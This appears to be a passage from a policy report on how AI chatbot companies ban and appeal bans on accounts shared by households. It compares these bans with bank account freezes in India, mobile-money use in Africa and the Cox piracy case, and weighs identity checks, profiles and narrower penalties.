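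In August, the Allahabad court said it was "flooded" with petitions about frozen accounts and ordered banks to publicise the complaints process at branches and online, Upadhyay reported. *Allahabad High Court Asks Centre To Find Solution To Indefinite Freezing* (Upadhyay, 2026) reports that in November the court was still asking the central government to solve the problem of indefinite freezes on people whose details criminals had misused. The January procedure had evidently not solved it.

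The holds have not helped victims much either. By November 2025, about 1.7 billion of the 76 billion rupees that the platform had saved, or 2%, had gone back to them. Roy's *Digital arrest scams* reports that on 30 November 2026 the Supreme Court told banks to release money to victims within 48 hours of a refund order. That should speed up payment once a refund is ordered, but it doesn't set a deadline for releasing an innocent recipient's account.

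### How often fraud alarms are wrong

Banks seldom publish how often their fraud software flags honest customers, and the best-known figures are for card payments. A widely quoted industry estimate from around 2018 was that only one in five card-fraud alerts was correct. That year, researchers at MIT tested new software on 1.85 million transactions from a large bank, and it raised 54% fewer false alarms than the bank's existing system. Because a mistaken card alert often blocks only a single purchase, banks can tolerate more errors in card alerts than they should in account freezes.

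Mule accounts are difficult to detect accurately because they are rare. Suppose a bank has a million accounts, of which 1,000 are mules, and its software catches 900 of the mules but wrongly flags 1% of the honest accounts. It will flag 9,990 honest accounts, about 92% of all those flagged. A bank that starts from a victim's complaint has far fewer accounts to examine and should do better, at least among those that received money directly from the victim.

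If 1% of the 3.2 million accounts on India's registry were listed by mistake, that would be 32,000 accounts. The Hitavada's *MoU signed to curb mule accounts* reports that, under an agreement signed in May 2026, the registry will also supply data to MuleHunter, detection software developed by a Reserve Bank subsidiary. A wrong entry could then count against someone at several banks.

Women's World Banking's *Socially Engineered Financial Fraud and Scams* says that bank fraud in India reportedly fell by 61% in 2025 after banks began using the software MuleHunter. This may mean the software works, but other anti-fraud measures were expanding at the same time. The figure also doesn't show how many honest customers MuleHunter flagged.

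### Using another person's mobile money

In much of Africa, a phone number can work like a bank account. With mobile money, people store and send money through their phones, and local agents exchange it for cash. The operator registers the account under the same name as the SIM, but anyone with the SIM and PIN can use it.

In the World Bank's 2021 Findex survey, about three in ten mobile-money account holders in Sub-Saharan Africa could not use their account without help from a relative or agent, and women were more likely than men to need help. Not all of them let the helper operate the account, but a customer who can't read the menu may well tell the agent her PIN, and whatever the agent then does will look exactly like her own activity in the records.

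Some people use an account in someone else's name because they can't open their own. In Uganda, many refugees lacked the documents to register a SIM until the telecom regulator relaxed the rules in 2019. Some relied on SIMs that other people had registered. A refugee could lose her savings if the registered owner reclaimed the number, and the owner could be blamed for transactions he knew nothing about.

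Security advice usually assumes that each account has one user. Women's World Banking describes a randomised study by the mobile operator Airtel in Uganda, in which customers played voice-based phone games about avoiding fraud. The share who lost money fell from 7.1% to 5.7%, and among women from 8.3% to 5.7%. Players also got better at protecting their PINs and checking for SIMs registered without permission. Keeping a PIN secret is good advice for most people, but a woman who depends on her daughter to send money for her has to share it.

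Kenya's main mobile-money service, M-Pesa, has a feature called Hakikisha that shows the sender the recipient's registered name before a transfer. Women's World Banking credits it with reducing daily requests to reverse payments from 12,000 to 4,000. But if a woman uses a SIM registered in her brother's name, her customers will see his name and may think they have the wrong number. The check is still useful because the sender can phone her before paying.

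### Blacklisted for someone else's loan

Since 2012, Kenyans have been able to borrow small amounts through M-Pesa within minutes. If a borrower doesn't repay, the lender can report the default to a credit reference bureau, which records it under the borrower's national identity number. These records are commonly known as a blacklist, and other lenders may refuse anyone on it. Some employers have also asked job applicants for a clearance certificate from a bureau.

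Suppose a man in Kisumu lends his phone to his nephew, who knows the PIN. The nephew uses it to borrow 2,000 shillings (about $15), sends the money to himself and doesn't repay it. The lender's records show a loan to the uncle, taken on his phone with his PIN, so a credit bureau lists the uncle as a defaulter. He may not find out until he applies for a loan to buy seed.

If a woman uses a SIM in her husband's name, her borrowing affects his credit record. When she repays on time, his record improves, but she still has no credit history of her own with the lenders. If they separate, she may lose the account and the history she built with it.

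According to a widely cited estimate, lenders had reported about 2.7 million Kenyans as defaulters by 2019, including about 400,000 who owed less than $2. Most of the 2.7 million had probably borrowed the money themselves, but the estimate doesn't show how many had lent someone their phone.

In April 2020, Kenya's central bank stopped lenders from reporting debts below 1,000 shillings (about $10) to credit bureaus and barred unregulated digital lenders from reporting to them at all. New rules in 2022 required digital lenders to get a licence and prohibited them from using a defaulter's phone contacts to collect debts. Lenders had often called relatives and friends who had nothing to do with the loans.

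In November 2022, the central bank announced a scheme to help up to 4.2 million people who had defaulted on mobile loans from banks. They owed about 30 billion shillings, or roughly 7,000 shillings ($58) each. Participating lenders would forgive half of the debt if the borrower repaid the rest within about six months.

These reforms made the blacklist less harsh for everyone on it, including people listed for somebody else's loan, but didn't make it easier to establish who had taken the loan. The Kisumu uncle's 2,000-shilling debt would be above the reporting threshold, and under the 2022 scheme he would have had to pay half of his nephew's debt to clear his name.

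### Effects on women

The evidence on gender is mostly about who loses money to fraud, not who gets penalised for it. Women's World Banking cites a survey in Côte d'Ivoire in which 16% of women and 12% of men said they had lost money to a scam. It also notes that the World Bank found no gender difference worldwide, so the gap in Côte d'Ivoire may not be typical.

Because women are more often the co-users, a freeze on a husband's account can block his wife's earnings along with his. If the account is in her name and her husband or son receives stolen money in it, the police will come to her first.

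A bad experience may also keep people away from financial services. In research that Women's World Banking cites, 62% of women who had chosen not to use digital finance mentioned security fears. That figure doesn't measure fear of a wrongful freeze, but a woman who has seen a neighbour lose access to savings because of a customer's payment might reasonably prefer cash.

### Money trails and chat logs

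The safeguards that Indian courts have demanded for bank accounts would make sense for AI accounts too. An AI company can record why it connects an account with an offence, tell the holder about the penalty, review the penalty after a fixed period, and limit it to what the evidence supports.

Holding only the disputed amount is harder for an AI company to copy. Because rupees are interchangeable, a bank can set aside 1,000 of them, let the family spend the rest, and return the held money to the victim. An AI company could remove a conversation about fraudulent text messages, but this wouldn't undo the fraud or stop the same person from starting another conversation. Its penalty has to restrict future use, which affects everyone on a shared account.

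Money transfers also leave better evidence than chatbot text. Each transfer has an amount, a time, a sender and a recipient, and two banks can compare their records of it. In the Kisumu example, the records show that the loan went from the uncle's account to his nephew's, which supports the uncle's story. Text from a chatbot can leave the app as a screenshot or a few handwritten lines, and the AI company may never learn who used it.

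A money trail, like a chat log, doesn't show who was holding the phone, but a bank can follow the money to see who benefited and ask the account holder to come to a branch. If the son in Bihar had moved stolen money through his father's account and then into his own, an investigator would have a reason to question him. If he only drafts the fraudulent messages on his father's ChatGPT account, OpenAI has the text and the time he wrote it, but the only name on the account is his father's.

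## Appeals and identity checks for people who share

If OpenAI closes the father's account in Bihar, four people lose access, but only he is likely to hear why. OpenAI "may notify" users of a penalty and give reasons, and it sends the message to the account's email address. His daughter could try to log in on the family phone and see only an error. OpenAI's *Oops! You do not have an account* explains that the error means either the owner deleted the account or OpenAI deactivated it, and that the user should check their inbox.

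### Who can file an appeal

The email contains an appeal link. Someone who can't open the email can use a general appeal form, and someone who never received the email can ask in the support chat. The chat may be the only practical route for Indians who signed up with a phone number and have no email address.

OpenAI asks for the account's user ID and organisation ID, context about how the person used the service, and the dates of any suspected break-in. It also asks for card details if a stranger ran up charges. Few people will have written down their user ID before losing access. The other questions suit someone whose password was stolen, and OpenAI doesn't ask whether relatives use the account.

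People must log in to the banned account to see Anthropic's appeal form. This stops strangers from filing appeals, but it doesn't distinguish the account holder from anyone else who knows the password. If a family shares a Claude login, the son could file a careless appeal before his father hears of the ban. Anthropic also lets every banned user delete the account, so the son could erase chats that might have helped his father's case. A wife who uses her husband's login but doesn't know the password might be unable to appeal.

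Banned Claude users can export their data from the same screen without contacting Anthropic. For a mother who wants her letters to suppliers, this may matter more than the appeal. But Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation, so her access to the letters could depend on what her son did. An export of a shared account would presumably contain everyone's chats, so a man who downloads it to find out what went wrong may read what his wife asked about contraception. OpenAI's help page on closed accounts doesn't mention exports.

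A household has a better chance of resolving a problem at the warning stage. OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* explains how to contest a warning and advises people to make sure that "only authorized users have access". That is good advice if the account holder sees the warning, but in the Bihar example the son dismissed it.

### "Someone else typed it"

The father's best defence is that his son sent the messages. This is true, but the chat log can't confirm it because it would look the same if the father had sent them. He could show that he was at work that evening, or argue that the messages don't sound like him. A sceptical reviewer could answer that he has a phone at work, and that people write differently when they pose as a bank.

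His explanation also admits that the family broke OpenAI's rule against sharing an account, so telling the truth may replace one ground for the ban with another. OpenAI might well overlook the sharing, but he can't know that before he appeals.

He might be tempted to blame a hacker instead, since OpenAI has a procedure for hacked accounts and the form makes it easier to report an intruder than his son. That would be a lie, and a fairly weak one if every message came from the family's own phone. OpenAI also warns that misusing the complaints process can lead to further action.

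Reviewers have good reason to doubt people who blame a relative. Suppose 100 people appeal against bans for fraud that somebody did commit on their accounts. In 20 cases a relative committed it, and all 20 account holders say so. If a quarter of the other 80 make the same claim falsely, 40 people blame a relative and half of them are telling the truth. If people learn that the excuse works and all 80 use it, only one in five is telling the truth. A company that accepted the excuse would then restore four fraudsters' accounts for every innocent person's.

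A reviewer may believe the father and still reject his appeal, because restoring the account would also restore the son's access. Google, for example, rejected Jennifer Watkins's appeals without disputing that her sons had uploaded the video.

### How often appeals succeed

Anthropic publishes the number of appeals it receives and the number of bans it overturns. The percentages below are calculated from its totals.

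| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bans | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Appeals as a share of bans | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Bans overturned | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Overturned, as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Overturned, as a share of bans | 0.12% | 0.37% |

Appeals grew roughly in line with bans, but successful appeals grew about 25-fold. Anthropic doesn't explain the change. It may have made more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become more willing to correct them. A single faulty rule may also have led Anthropic to ban thousands of people at once and then reverse those bans together. People seem to have appealed more readily a year earlier, when Anthropic received 35,000 appeals for 690,000 bans, a rate of 5.1%.

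Treating 0.37% as the share of bans that were wrong assumes that every ban without an appeal was correct. Many of those bans surely were, since spammers seldom have reason to appeal. Others may have been mistakes that went unappealed because the user couldn't log in, didn't understand the form or opened a new account instead.

The 10.6% figure has a different problem. People who think they are innocent are probably more likely to appeal, so appealed bans are probably wrong more often than bans in general. Reviewers also uphold some wrong bans and reverse some correct ones.

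Anthropic's numbers are compatible with a wide range of wrongful ban rates, because the true rate depends heavily on how many wrongly banned people appeal. If reviewers get every appeal right and half of all wrongly banned users appeal, the 42,000 successes imply 84,000 wrongful bans, or 0.7% of the total. If only one in twenty of those users appeals, the figure is 840,000, or 7.4%. If reviewers also recognise only half of the valid appeals, that 7.4% doubles to nearly 15%.

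A random audit could narrow this down. Anthropic could draw 2,000 bans at random, whether or not anyone had appealed, and have experienced staff judge each case without seeing the earlier reviewer's conclusion. If they found 60 mistakes, the estimated error rate would be 3%, plus or minus about 0.75 percentage points, or roughly 260,000 to 430,000 wrongful bans in the half-year. At half an hour per case, the audit would take one person about six months.

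Automated sign-ups could make up most of such a sample, so Anthropic would learn more by sampling older accounts and accounts in different regions separately. It could also ask the auditors to note signs that several people had used an account. They often would not know who typed a message, and under the current rules they would count the ban on the Bihar family as correct. But they could estimate how many bans affect a household, which nobody outside the companies can do now.

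OpenAI's figures don't allow a useful comparison, because its headline figures for the first half of 2026 leave out bans and appeals, and its EU data on complaints covers only European users. The European Commission reports that social platforms in the EU have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed internally. That is nearly three times Anthropic's latest rate, but the total includes decisions about individual posts, which may be easier to reverse than bans.

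OpenAI wrote in its European filing for 2024 that a person reviews appeals against closed accounts. One user's experience in June 2026 raises some doubt about whether this still always happens. In *Account Deactivated*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, the user reported an automated rejection, while OpenAI's support staff acknowledged that a fault had wrongly deactivated some accounts. A person may have made the decision and software just sent the reply. The thread also doesn't establish that the fault affected this user, but if it did, his appeal failed to correct an error that OpenAI knew about.

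### Showing a passport to a chatbot company

Anthropic asks some users to prove who they are, either when they use certain features or as part of routine checks. Its *Identity verification on Claude* explains that a person needs a phone with a camera and a passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. The document must be an undamaged, in-date physical original with a photo. Anthropic doesn't accept photocopies, scans, temporary paper documents or digital IDs.

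These requirements could cause problems in India even for people with valid identification. Aadhaar, the national identity scheme, lets people show their details in an app or on a downloaded printout, and officials should accept either. Anthropic's rules exclude the app and perhaps the printout. A woman who has never needed a passport or a driving licence may have no other document that qualifies.

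Only about 80% of adults in Sub-Saharan Africa have official identification, up from 72% in 2017, according to the World Bank's *Global progress in identification*, which draws on national surveys from 2024. The figure is below 70% in nine countries. In most other regions, nearly all adults have identification. Over half of the 800 million people worldwide without proof of identity are children whose births were never registered.

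The average hides large gaps in ID ownership between women and men in some countries. Women's World Banking's *Why women lack ID* (2026) identifies nine countries where women are behind by more than five percentage points, down from 15 in 2021. Eight are in Sub-Saharan Africa, including Nigeria, and the other is Pakistan. Niger has the widest gap, at over 20 points.

Women without ID in these countries most often blamed the distance to a registration office (47%) or missing paperwork (42%), and 35% mentioned the fees. In Guinea and Togo, about two-thirds lacked the documents they needed to apply. Some people need an ID to get those documents.

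They also said that the most common consequence was being unable to buy a SIM card. A woman who can't buy one will probably use somebody else's number to go online. People who can't pass an identity check are therefore likely to be co-users already, and banning the account holder would leave them with no account of their own to use instead.

### How well face matching works

A selfie check compares the user's face with the photo on the document. It can reject the right person or accept the wrong one, and the two errors affect shared accounts differently.

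*A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) tested five products. Between August 2023 and April 2024, a US government agency had 3,991 people try them on their own phones. Everyone used their own ID, so every rejection was a mistake. Four products wrongly rejected between 10.5% and 15.8% of people, and the fifth rejected 53.1%. One product rejected Black participants and people with darker skin significantly more often than average, while the most accurate product had no significant differences between groups.

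Anthropic allows several attempts at an identity check and has a help form for people who use them up. If a product rejects 10.5% of honest users and each attempt is independent, only about one user in 900 would fail three times in a row. The real rate is probably much higher, particularly among people with old phones, because a scratched card or a poor camera will spoil the next attempt too.

Newer systems vary even more widely. In 2025, the US Department of Homeland Security tested 16 of them on 1,632 volunteers in Maryland, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Ten met the department's minimum standards. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* says that three wrongly rejected more than half of genuine users, while one vendor reported an error rate below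 0.08%. Knowing that a company uses face matching therefore tells us little unless we also know which product it uses and how it is set up.

In the same test, false matches on the median system were 11 times as common when the impostor was demographically similar to the person on the ID. Sisters usually resemble each other more than strangers of the same age and background do, so a woman might have an even better chance of passing with her sister's ID. However, one of the better systems made only 50 false matches in 250,000 comparisons of similar people, so a good product should stop most attempts to use an unrelated person's ID.

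Face recognition software also confuses people within some demographic groups more often than within others. *FRTE Demographics*, from the American standards institute NIST, explains that this can happen even with excellent photos, often because the software learned from too few faces from that group. Wrongful rejections depend more on photo quality. For example, poor lighting can cause them among dark-skinned people.

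*Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (Geradts, 2026) tested eight face comparison systems on images of 4,991 computer-generated people. Differences between demographic groups were negligible on passport photos but large on poor-quality images like those from security cameras, where South Asian and Afro-Caribbean faces had two to three times the average rate of false matches. Tests on real photographs also found a bias against South Asian faces, though its size varied a lot between datasets. The newer systems were more accurate but did not treat the groups more equally.

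A selfie in good light is much more like a passport photo than a security camera still, so ethnic bias may be a smaller obstacle to passing Anthropic's checks than missing documents. But both American trials tested people in the United States, so neither is a good guide to how often the checks fail for someone in rural Pakistan with a cheap phone and a worn identity card.

Checking that the card itself is genuine appears to be harder. The Department of Homeland Security tested seven systems that do this, and only one met its security target, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. A determined offender with a good forgery might pass a check that would reject an honest user with a damaged card.

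### What a check can settle

Identity checks can still help some people who share. Their value depends on why the person lost access.

| Reason for losing access | What the account holder can prove |
|---|---|
| Software took an adult for a child | That he is an adult |
| The company mistook a woman for her banned son | That they are two people |
| A stranger broke into the account | That he is the owner, but not that someone broke in |
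| A relative broke the rules on his login | That he is the owner, which nobody disputed |

The second row is the best argument for identity checks in a household with separate accounts. If Anthropic closed a mother's account because she and her son used the same phone, she could show her identity card and prove in minutes that they are different people, which no analysis of devices or internet addresses could do. Her son's ban could then apply only to him, and Anthropic would have less reason to restrict the phone or number that the rest of the family needs.

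Identity checks would also make it harder for a dangerous user to return, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter did. In *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*, the market research company Forrester expects the checks to deter misuse and help Anthropic connect activity with the right user. Forrester also warns that Anthropic may find it difficult to defend the fairness of its appeals to a very large number of people. To stop banned users from returning, Anthropic would have to ask for identification before people could use a new account, but it currently asks only some users.

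An identity check can't show who wrote a particular message when several people use one login. The father took his selfie on Tuesday, so it doesn't show who wrote the bank messages on Sunday. Anthropic can consult the verification record when it reviews an appeal, but the record would contain only his name and face, and a reviewer might take it as further evidence against him.

It could also make his penalty worse. After an ordinary ban, he can open another account with a different email address, even if the rules forbid it. If the company ties the ban to his passport, he may be unable to return, while his son, who has never shown his identity card, can open a new account with a clean record.

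Asking for a selfie before every conversation would come closer to identifying the person typing. But the phone could change hands a minute later, and a daughter who types for her mother would appear to be the user. The selfies would also be a great nuisance for everyone else and exclude people without identity documents.

### Legal rights to an appeal

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users the right to challenge a platform's decision to suspend or delete their account. They can complain to the company under Article 20, and they can take the dispute to an independent body under Article 21 instead of going to court, as the Stanford Center for Internet and Society explains. The company must not rely on software alone to decide complaints.

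These articles apply to online platforms, which the Act defines as services that spread users' material to the public. A private conversation with a chatbot doesn't clearly fit that definition. OpenAI includes ChatGPT in its report under the Act and accepts that users can contest "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20. Anthropic considers only some aspects of Claude.ai to be covered by the Act.

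On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, the first time it had put a chatbot in one of the Act's strictest categories, Hajdari (2026) reported in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The designation requires OpenAI to assess and reduce risks to society, but it probably won't do much for someone whose account has been closed, because search engines don't have the same duty as platforms to hear appeals. Claude is far from qualifying for this category, since Anthropic puts its EU users well below the threshold of 45 million a month.

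Independent review is even further off. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) lists six services whose decisions the centre can examine, all of them social media. A presentation published by Better Internet for Kids (2026) calls on the EU to add chatbots to the Act as a separate category when it reviews the law in 2027. That would at least settle which rules apply to chatbots.

Someone in the EU who shares another person's account might have a stronger right to appeal than the companies' forms suggest. The Digital Services Act protects anyone who uses a service, which arguably includes a daughter on her father's login. However, the right to contest a suspension applies to the user's own account, and a company would say the account is the father's. European data protection law also lets people ask for human review of some decisions made solely by software, but only if the effects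 on them are serious, and it's unclear whether losing access to a chatbot is serious enough.

The family in Bihar can't rely on any of this. India's 2021 rules for online intermediaries require companies to appoint a grievance officer and decide complaints within a fixed period. A dissatisfied user can then appeal to the government committee that also sends orders to WhatsApp. The rules apply to companies that store or transmit material on other people's behalf. That clearly includes WhatsApp, but it is less clear whether it includes a company whose chatbot writes its own replies.

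The largest social media companies in India must also tell users why they remove material and let them dispute the removal. This duty probably doesn't apply to ChatGPT or Claude, because it covers services whose main purpose is to let users interact with one another. The father could still write to OpenAI or go to court, but these rules give him no clear right to make OpenAI reconsider the ban.

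## Ways to narrow a penalty, and what they cost

An appeal probably won't distinguish the son in Bihar from his relatives, so a company that wants to spare them needs a narrower penalty from the start. AI companies already use some of the options below. Every option makes things a little easier for offenders, and some are easy to abuse.

### Refusing a request or restricting a subject

The mildest response is to refuse the request and leave the account alone. This affects only the person typing, so the company doesn't need to know who that is or how many people share the login. An AI company can do this because its software processes every request before answering it. Internet providers don't have this option. Joshua Rosenkranz, a lawyer for the American provider Cox, told the U.S. Supreme Court in a music piracy case that its customers' activity is "invisible to us in real time", according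 to the transcript of *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment, et al* (2025).

An offender can try again, though. Suppose a filter catches 95% of disguised requests for help with a fraud. Someone who makes 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. The company could count refusals and act after a certain number, but the count would again combine the behaviour of everyone on the account.

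Alternatively, the company could restrict one subject. After a dangerous question about bacteria, it could apply stricter rules for biology to the account and leave everything else working. The mother could still write to her suppliers, and the daughter would lose help with only part of her science revision. OpenAI already does the reverse through a special access programme that gives some life science researchers a less restricted service.

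This kind of restriction works better against weapons misuse than against fraud. The son's fake bank messages are short, polite and about payments, and so are many of his mother's letters. A restriction broad enough to stop him would probably make the account useless for her business.

### Suspensions that end

A short suspension is harder to miss than a warning. The son could dismiss a warning on the family phone, but he couldn't hide that the account had stopped working for everyone. His father could then deal with him. The notice should probably name the broken rule without quoting the message, because whoever reads it may not be the person who wrote the message.

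Even a week without the account could set back a student who has an exam coming up, while an offender who uses the chatbot only occasionally can wait for access to return.

The best evidence on warnings and suspensions comes from piracy. Over about two years, copyright owners sent Cox more than 160,000 notices of illegal downloading by its subscribers. Cox responded with warnings and temporary suspensions, and a subscriber risked losing service after 13 notices, according to Sidley's *U.S. Supreme Court Clarifies Standard for Contributory Copyright Liability* (2026). Rosenkranz said that Cox suspended accounts 67,000 times and that 98% of the people accused stopped. Cox terminated only 32 subscribers for infringement.

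The 98% is Cox's own figure, and the music companies disputed how well the system worked. A subscriber who attracted no further notices may also have found a way to hide the downloads.

France has sent similar warnings since 2010. According to *Les enjeux et les différents instruments de lutte contre le piratage* (2025), a study by the media regulator Arcom, 75% of subscribers who are warned don't repeat the offence. Arcom runs the warning system, so it has an interest in this result. It acknowledges that many people moved to streaming and direct downloads, which the warnings don't cover, so some who appeared to stop may have switched methods.

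These results probably overstate how well warnings would deter fraud, since someone who earns money from an offence has more reason to continue than someone who wants free music. But they suggest that a company can deal with many minor offences without a permanent ban. An AI company could check this by randomly giving accounts with minor offences either a warning or a one-day suspension, then comparing how often the accounts in each group are used to break the rules again.

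### Profiles inside one account

Separate profiles would let a company ban the son without affecting his mother's letters. Each profile could have its own history, chatbot memory, estimated age and record of flags. Video services commonly offer similar profiles, but if anyone can open a profile, it provides little privacy and only weak evidence of who used it.

The photo app that Ahmed and colleagues tested in Dhaka had a more private design. On its single login screen, a shared password opened the gallery for relatives and a secret one opened the full collection. The two galleries looked almost the same, so a relative with the shared password had no obvious sign that another gallery existed.

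The 21 participants were 15 women and six men, aged 19 to 25. The researchers interviewed them about how they shared their phones, trained them to use the app, and interviewed them again after three weeks. They also collected the app's usage records, although three people's files were corrupted. Participants used the app on an average of 6.1 of the 21 days, with a range of two to 17 days. Just over half of all logins were to the secret gallery.

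All the participants said the app made it safer to share their phones, and none reported that anyone had found their secret photos. But six had trouble remembering two passwords, and six worried about typing the secret one in front of someone. Several women also faced questions from husbands or boyfriends. One boyfriend liked the app until he realised his girlfriend could also use it to hide photos from him.

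This evidence is encouraging but limited. The participants were mostly well-educated young adults who owned their phones, and they gave their opinions to the people who had built the app. The trial tested whether people could hide photos from relatives, not whether they would switch profiles every time a phone changed hands, which a chatbot company would need them to do.

Ahmed and colleagues suggested extending the design so that several people could each have a hidden account on the same phone. For a chatbot, this could work without a separate email address or phone number for each person. But enforcement could expose a hidden profile. If OpenAI emailed the father that it had banned a third profile on his account, he might discover one his wife had kept from him. Showing the notice only inside the affected profile would protect her, but he would know less about what people were doing on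 an account in his name.

Profiles are also easy to abuse. The son could use his mother's profile when she left it open, or create a new one after a ban. A company could limit each account to, say, five profiles and refuse to replace a banned one for several months. That would slow evasion, but he could still open a free account elsewhere.

### Family plans and cheap accounts

OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear to offer a household plan in 2026. Krater's *The Best AI Family Plan in 2026* found none from either company, though Krater sells a competing multi-user service and has reason to emphasise the gap. In *Request for Family Plans for ChatGPT Plus and reasonable pricing*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, users ask for one subscription covering four people with separate logins.

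Google may be a partial exception, because it lets relatives share some paid plans while each uses their own Google account. Having their own accounts would keep their activity separate if the shared plan includes the AI features they want.

OpenAI and Anthropic sell plans for several people, but designed them for workplaces. A ChatGPT Business workspace needs at least two paid seats, according to OpenAI, and Krater reports a minimum of five for Anthropic's equivalent. The OpenAI plan might suit a couple who run a shop together, but it makes less sense for a family that wants help with homework.

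A household plan seems technically feasible. OpenAI already lets some subscribers use their paid allowance in other companies' tools, although OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Plus* warns that this doesn't permit sharing a login or reselling access. OpenAI could presumably also let a subscriber's daughter use the allowance from her own account.

Lower prices also give people less reason to share a login. OpenAI launched a low-cost plan, ChatGPT Go, in India in August 2025 and worldwide in January 2026 (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Go, now available worldwide*, 2026). Five friends who once shared a more expensive subscription might now each buy their own Go plan.

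A cheap plan won't help much if people share accounts for reasons other than price. Basic accounts are already free, and in some families logging out before handing over a phone looks like distrust. Cheap accounts also help offenders, who can buy several. A family plan is harder to abuse this way if the company caps its size, but banning every member for one person's offence would remove much of the plan's benefit.

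### Higher thresholds and locks that expire

If a company knows that several people use an account, it could require more flags before a ban. In the earlier example, five people sharing an account with a three-flag limit faced an 8% monthly risk of a wrongful ban. Raising the limit to five flags would reduce that risk to 0.37%, and raising it to six would reduce it to about 0.06%.

Cox's experience suggests the problem is real. Rosenkranz, arguing for Cox, said the connections with the most repeated accusations belonged to 15 regional internet providers, 10 universities, nine hotels and similar customers. He had reason to choose striking examples, but shared connections would get more notices even if their users behaved no worse than anyone else.

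The higher limit also lets offenders break the rules more often before they are banned. Someone with his own account would lose it at his third flag, but on the five-person account he could draw five flags in a month and keep access if nobody else drew any. A fraudster might also invent four relatives to get the higher limit. The company could reduce this risk by sending the account to a human reviewer after three flags and using the higher limit only for automatic bans. For a serious offence that a single message can establish, the limit shouldn't depend on the number of users.

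Companies could also stop locking phone numbers and devices indefinitely. If OpenAI limited its open-ended lock on banned users' numbers to 90 days for ordinary offences, most recycled Indian numbers would be unlocked before a new subscriber received them, because operators in India wait at least that long before reassigning a number.

An offender could also use the number again at that point, although he can already return by email. For the most serious offences, a company could keep the lock until it has evidence that the number has a new subscriber. A similar limit for devices would help people who buy a second-hand phone, though a family that keeps the same phone would still have to wait.

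### When to block everyone

One way to choose between these penalties is to block the whole account only if the expected harm prevented is greater than the total loss to co-users:

p × H × r > n × L

Here p is the chance that the offender will cause harm if he keeps access, H is the size of that harm, and r is the share of it that a full block would prevent beyond what a narrower penalty would. The number of co-users is n, and L is what each would lose. If one person broke the rules, n is also the number of innocent people on the account, even if the offender is a co-user, because the innocent account holder replaces him in the count.

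The table applies the rule to the Bihar family's account, where n is three. The other figures are invented, including a loss of 1,000 rupees per innocent person and a value of 50 million rupees per life.

| | Spam | Biological weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm if the offender keeps access | 1 in 2 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Size of the harm | 4,000 rupees | 1,000 deaths, or 50 billion rupees |
| Share that only a full block would prevent | 10% | 10% |
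| Expected harm prevented | 200 rupees | 50,000 rupees |
| Total loss to co-users | 3,000 rupees | 3,000 rupees |
| Decision | Narrower penalty | Full block |

In the spam case, a company could refuse the requests and suspend the account for a day. If the spammer had no co-users, the same rule would favour a ban, because nobody else would lose anything. In the weapons case, the chance of harm is 50,000 times smaller, but the possible harm is so large that a full block is still justified, and would be even if the chance were one in a million.

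The same calculation shows why a company shouldn't cut off an entire health chatbot if it can block one user. On the invented maternal-health line with 50,000 users, a full shutdown would cost about 50 million rupees, far more than the 50,000 rupees of expected harm it would prevent. Blocking a phone number with 2.4 innocent users would cost only 2,400 rupees.

The rule is sensitive to guesses about rare disasters. A company that imagines a bad enough outcome can justify banning almost anyone who mentions a poison, so it needs a realistic estimate of p that allows for false flags. If a farmer asks about storing pesticide, the chance of the same disaster might be one in ten billion, and a block would then prevent only half a rupee of expected harm.

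L is also hard to estimate. Losing access to a chatbot might be a nuisance for one person but make another lose several customer orders. A company that has to use an average can still reduce the loss by letting innocent users export their work or by making the block temporary.

### What if offenders blame their relatives?

Any leniency for shared accounts gives offenders a reason to claim they share one. Someone planning violence could say a brother typed the messages, keep access and use it to prepare an attack. A company that deliberately left such an account open would be even harder to defend than OpenAI was when it missed the Tumbler Ridge shooter's second account.

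The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a similar excuse in *Bastei Lübbe GmbH & Co. KG v Michael Strotzer* (2018), a case about an illegally shared audiobook. It ruled that the owner of an internet connection can't escape liability just by naming a family member who might have used it. The copyright owner must have an effective remedy, or courts must be able to order disclosure of the necessary information. Otherwise, two relatives could protect each other by saying nothing more.

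The severity of the offense also affects the argument. In the Cox case, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether an internet provider could escape liability if it refused to cut off users it knew were involved in child trafficking. Rosenkranz accepted that it could under his theory, according to Kaufman & Canoles' *Cox v. Sony Supreme Court Case*. Many people who would tolerate some illegal music downloads to keep a family online would object to that outcome.

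In severe cases, the company can therefore still close the shared login permanently, while letting the other users open their own accounts and recover their own work. Falsely blaming a brother would then gain the offender much less, because no explanation would reopen the login.

The offender might still borrow his sister's new account. If his offense was asking for help with a biological weapon, the company could have a person review the relatives' applications and apply stricter biology rules to their accounts for a time. It would also have to record that it had approved those accounts, or the software that links accounts might ban them for sharing a device with the offender.

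This wouldn't be enough for some relatives. A woman without identity documents may fail the check, and a family with one phone can't easily stop the offender from using it. The company would be accepting some unfairness to these relatives to lower the chance of a catastrophe. That seems reasonable if the offense was a credible weapons request, but much less so if it was spam.

### Should the account holder answer for everyone?

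The account holder agreed to the rules and often decides who uses the account. He can ask his son what happened, change the password or stop lending the phone, while the company sees only text. Holding him responsible gives him a reason to act and is simpler than trying to work out who typed each message.

Much of Cox's argument in *Cox v. Sony* concerned universities and hospitals, where cutting off service would affect many people. Justice Sonia Sotomayor noted that some of the accused subscribers were single-family households and asked why it would be unreasonable to disconnect them, according to IPWatchdog's *Cox v. Sony Arguments Signal Justices May Fashion Middle-Ground Liability Test* (2025).

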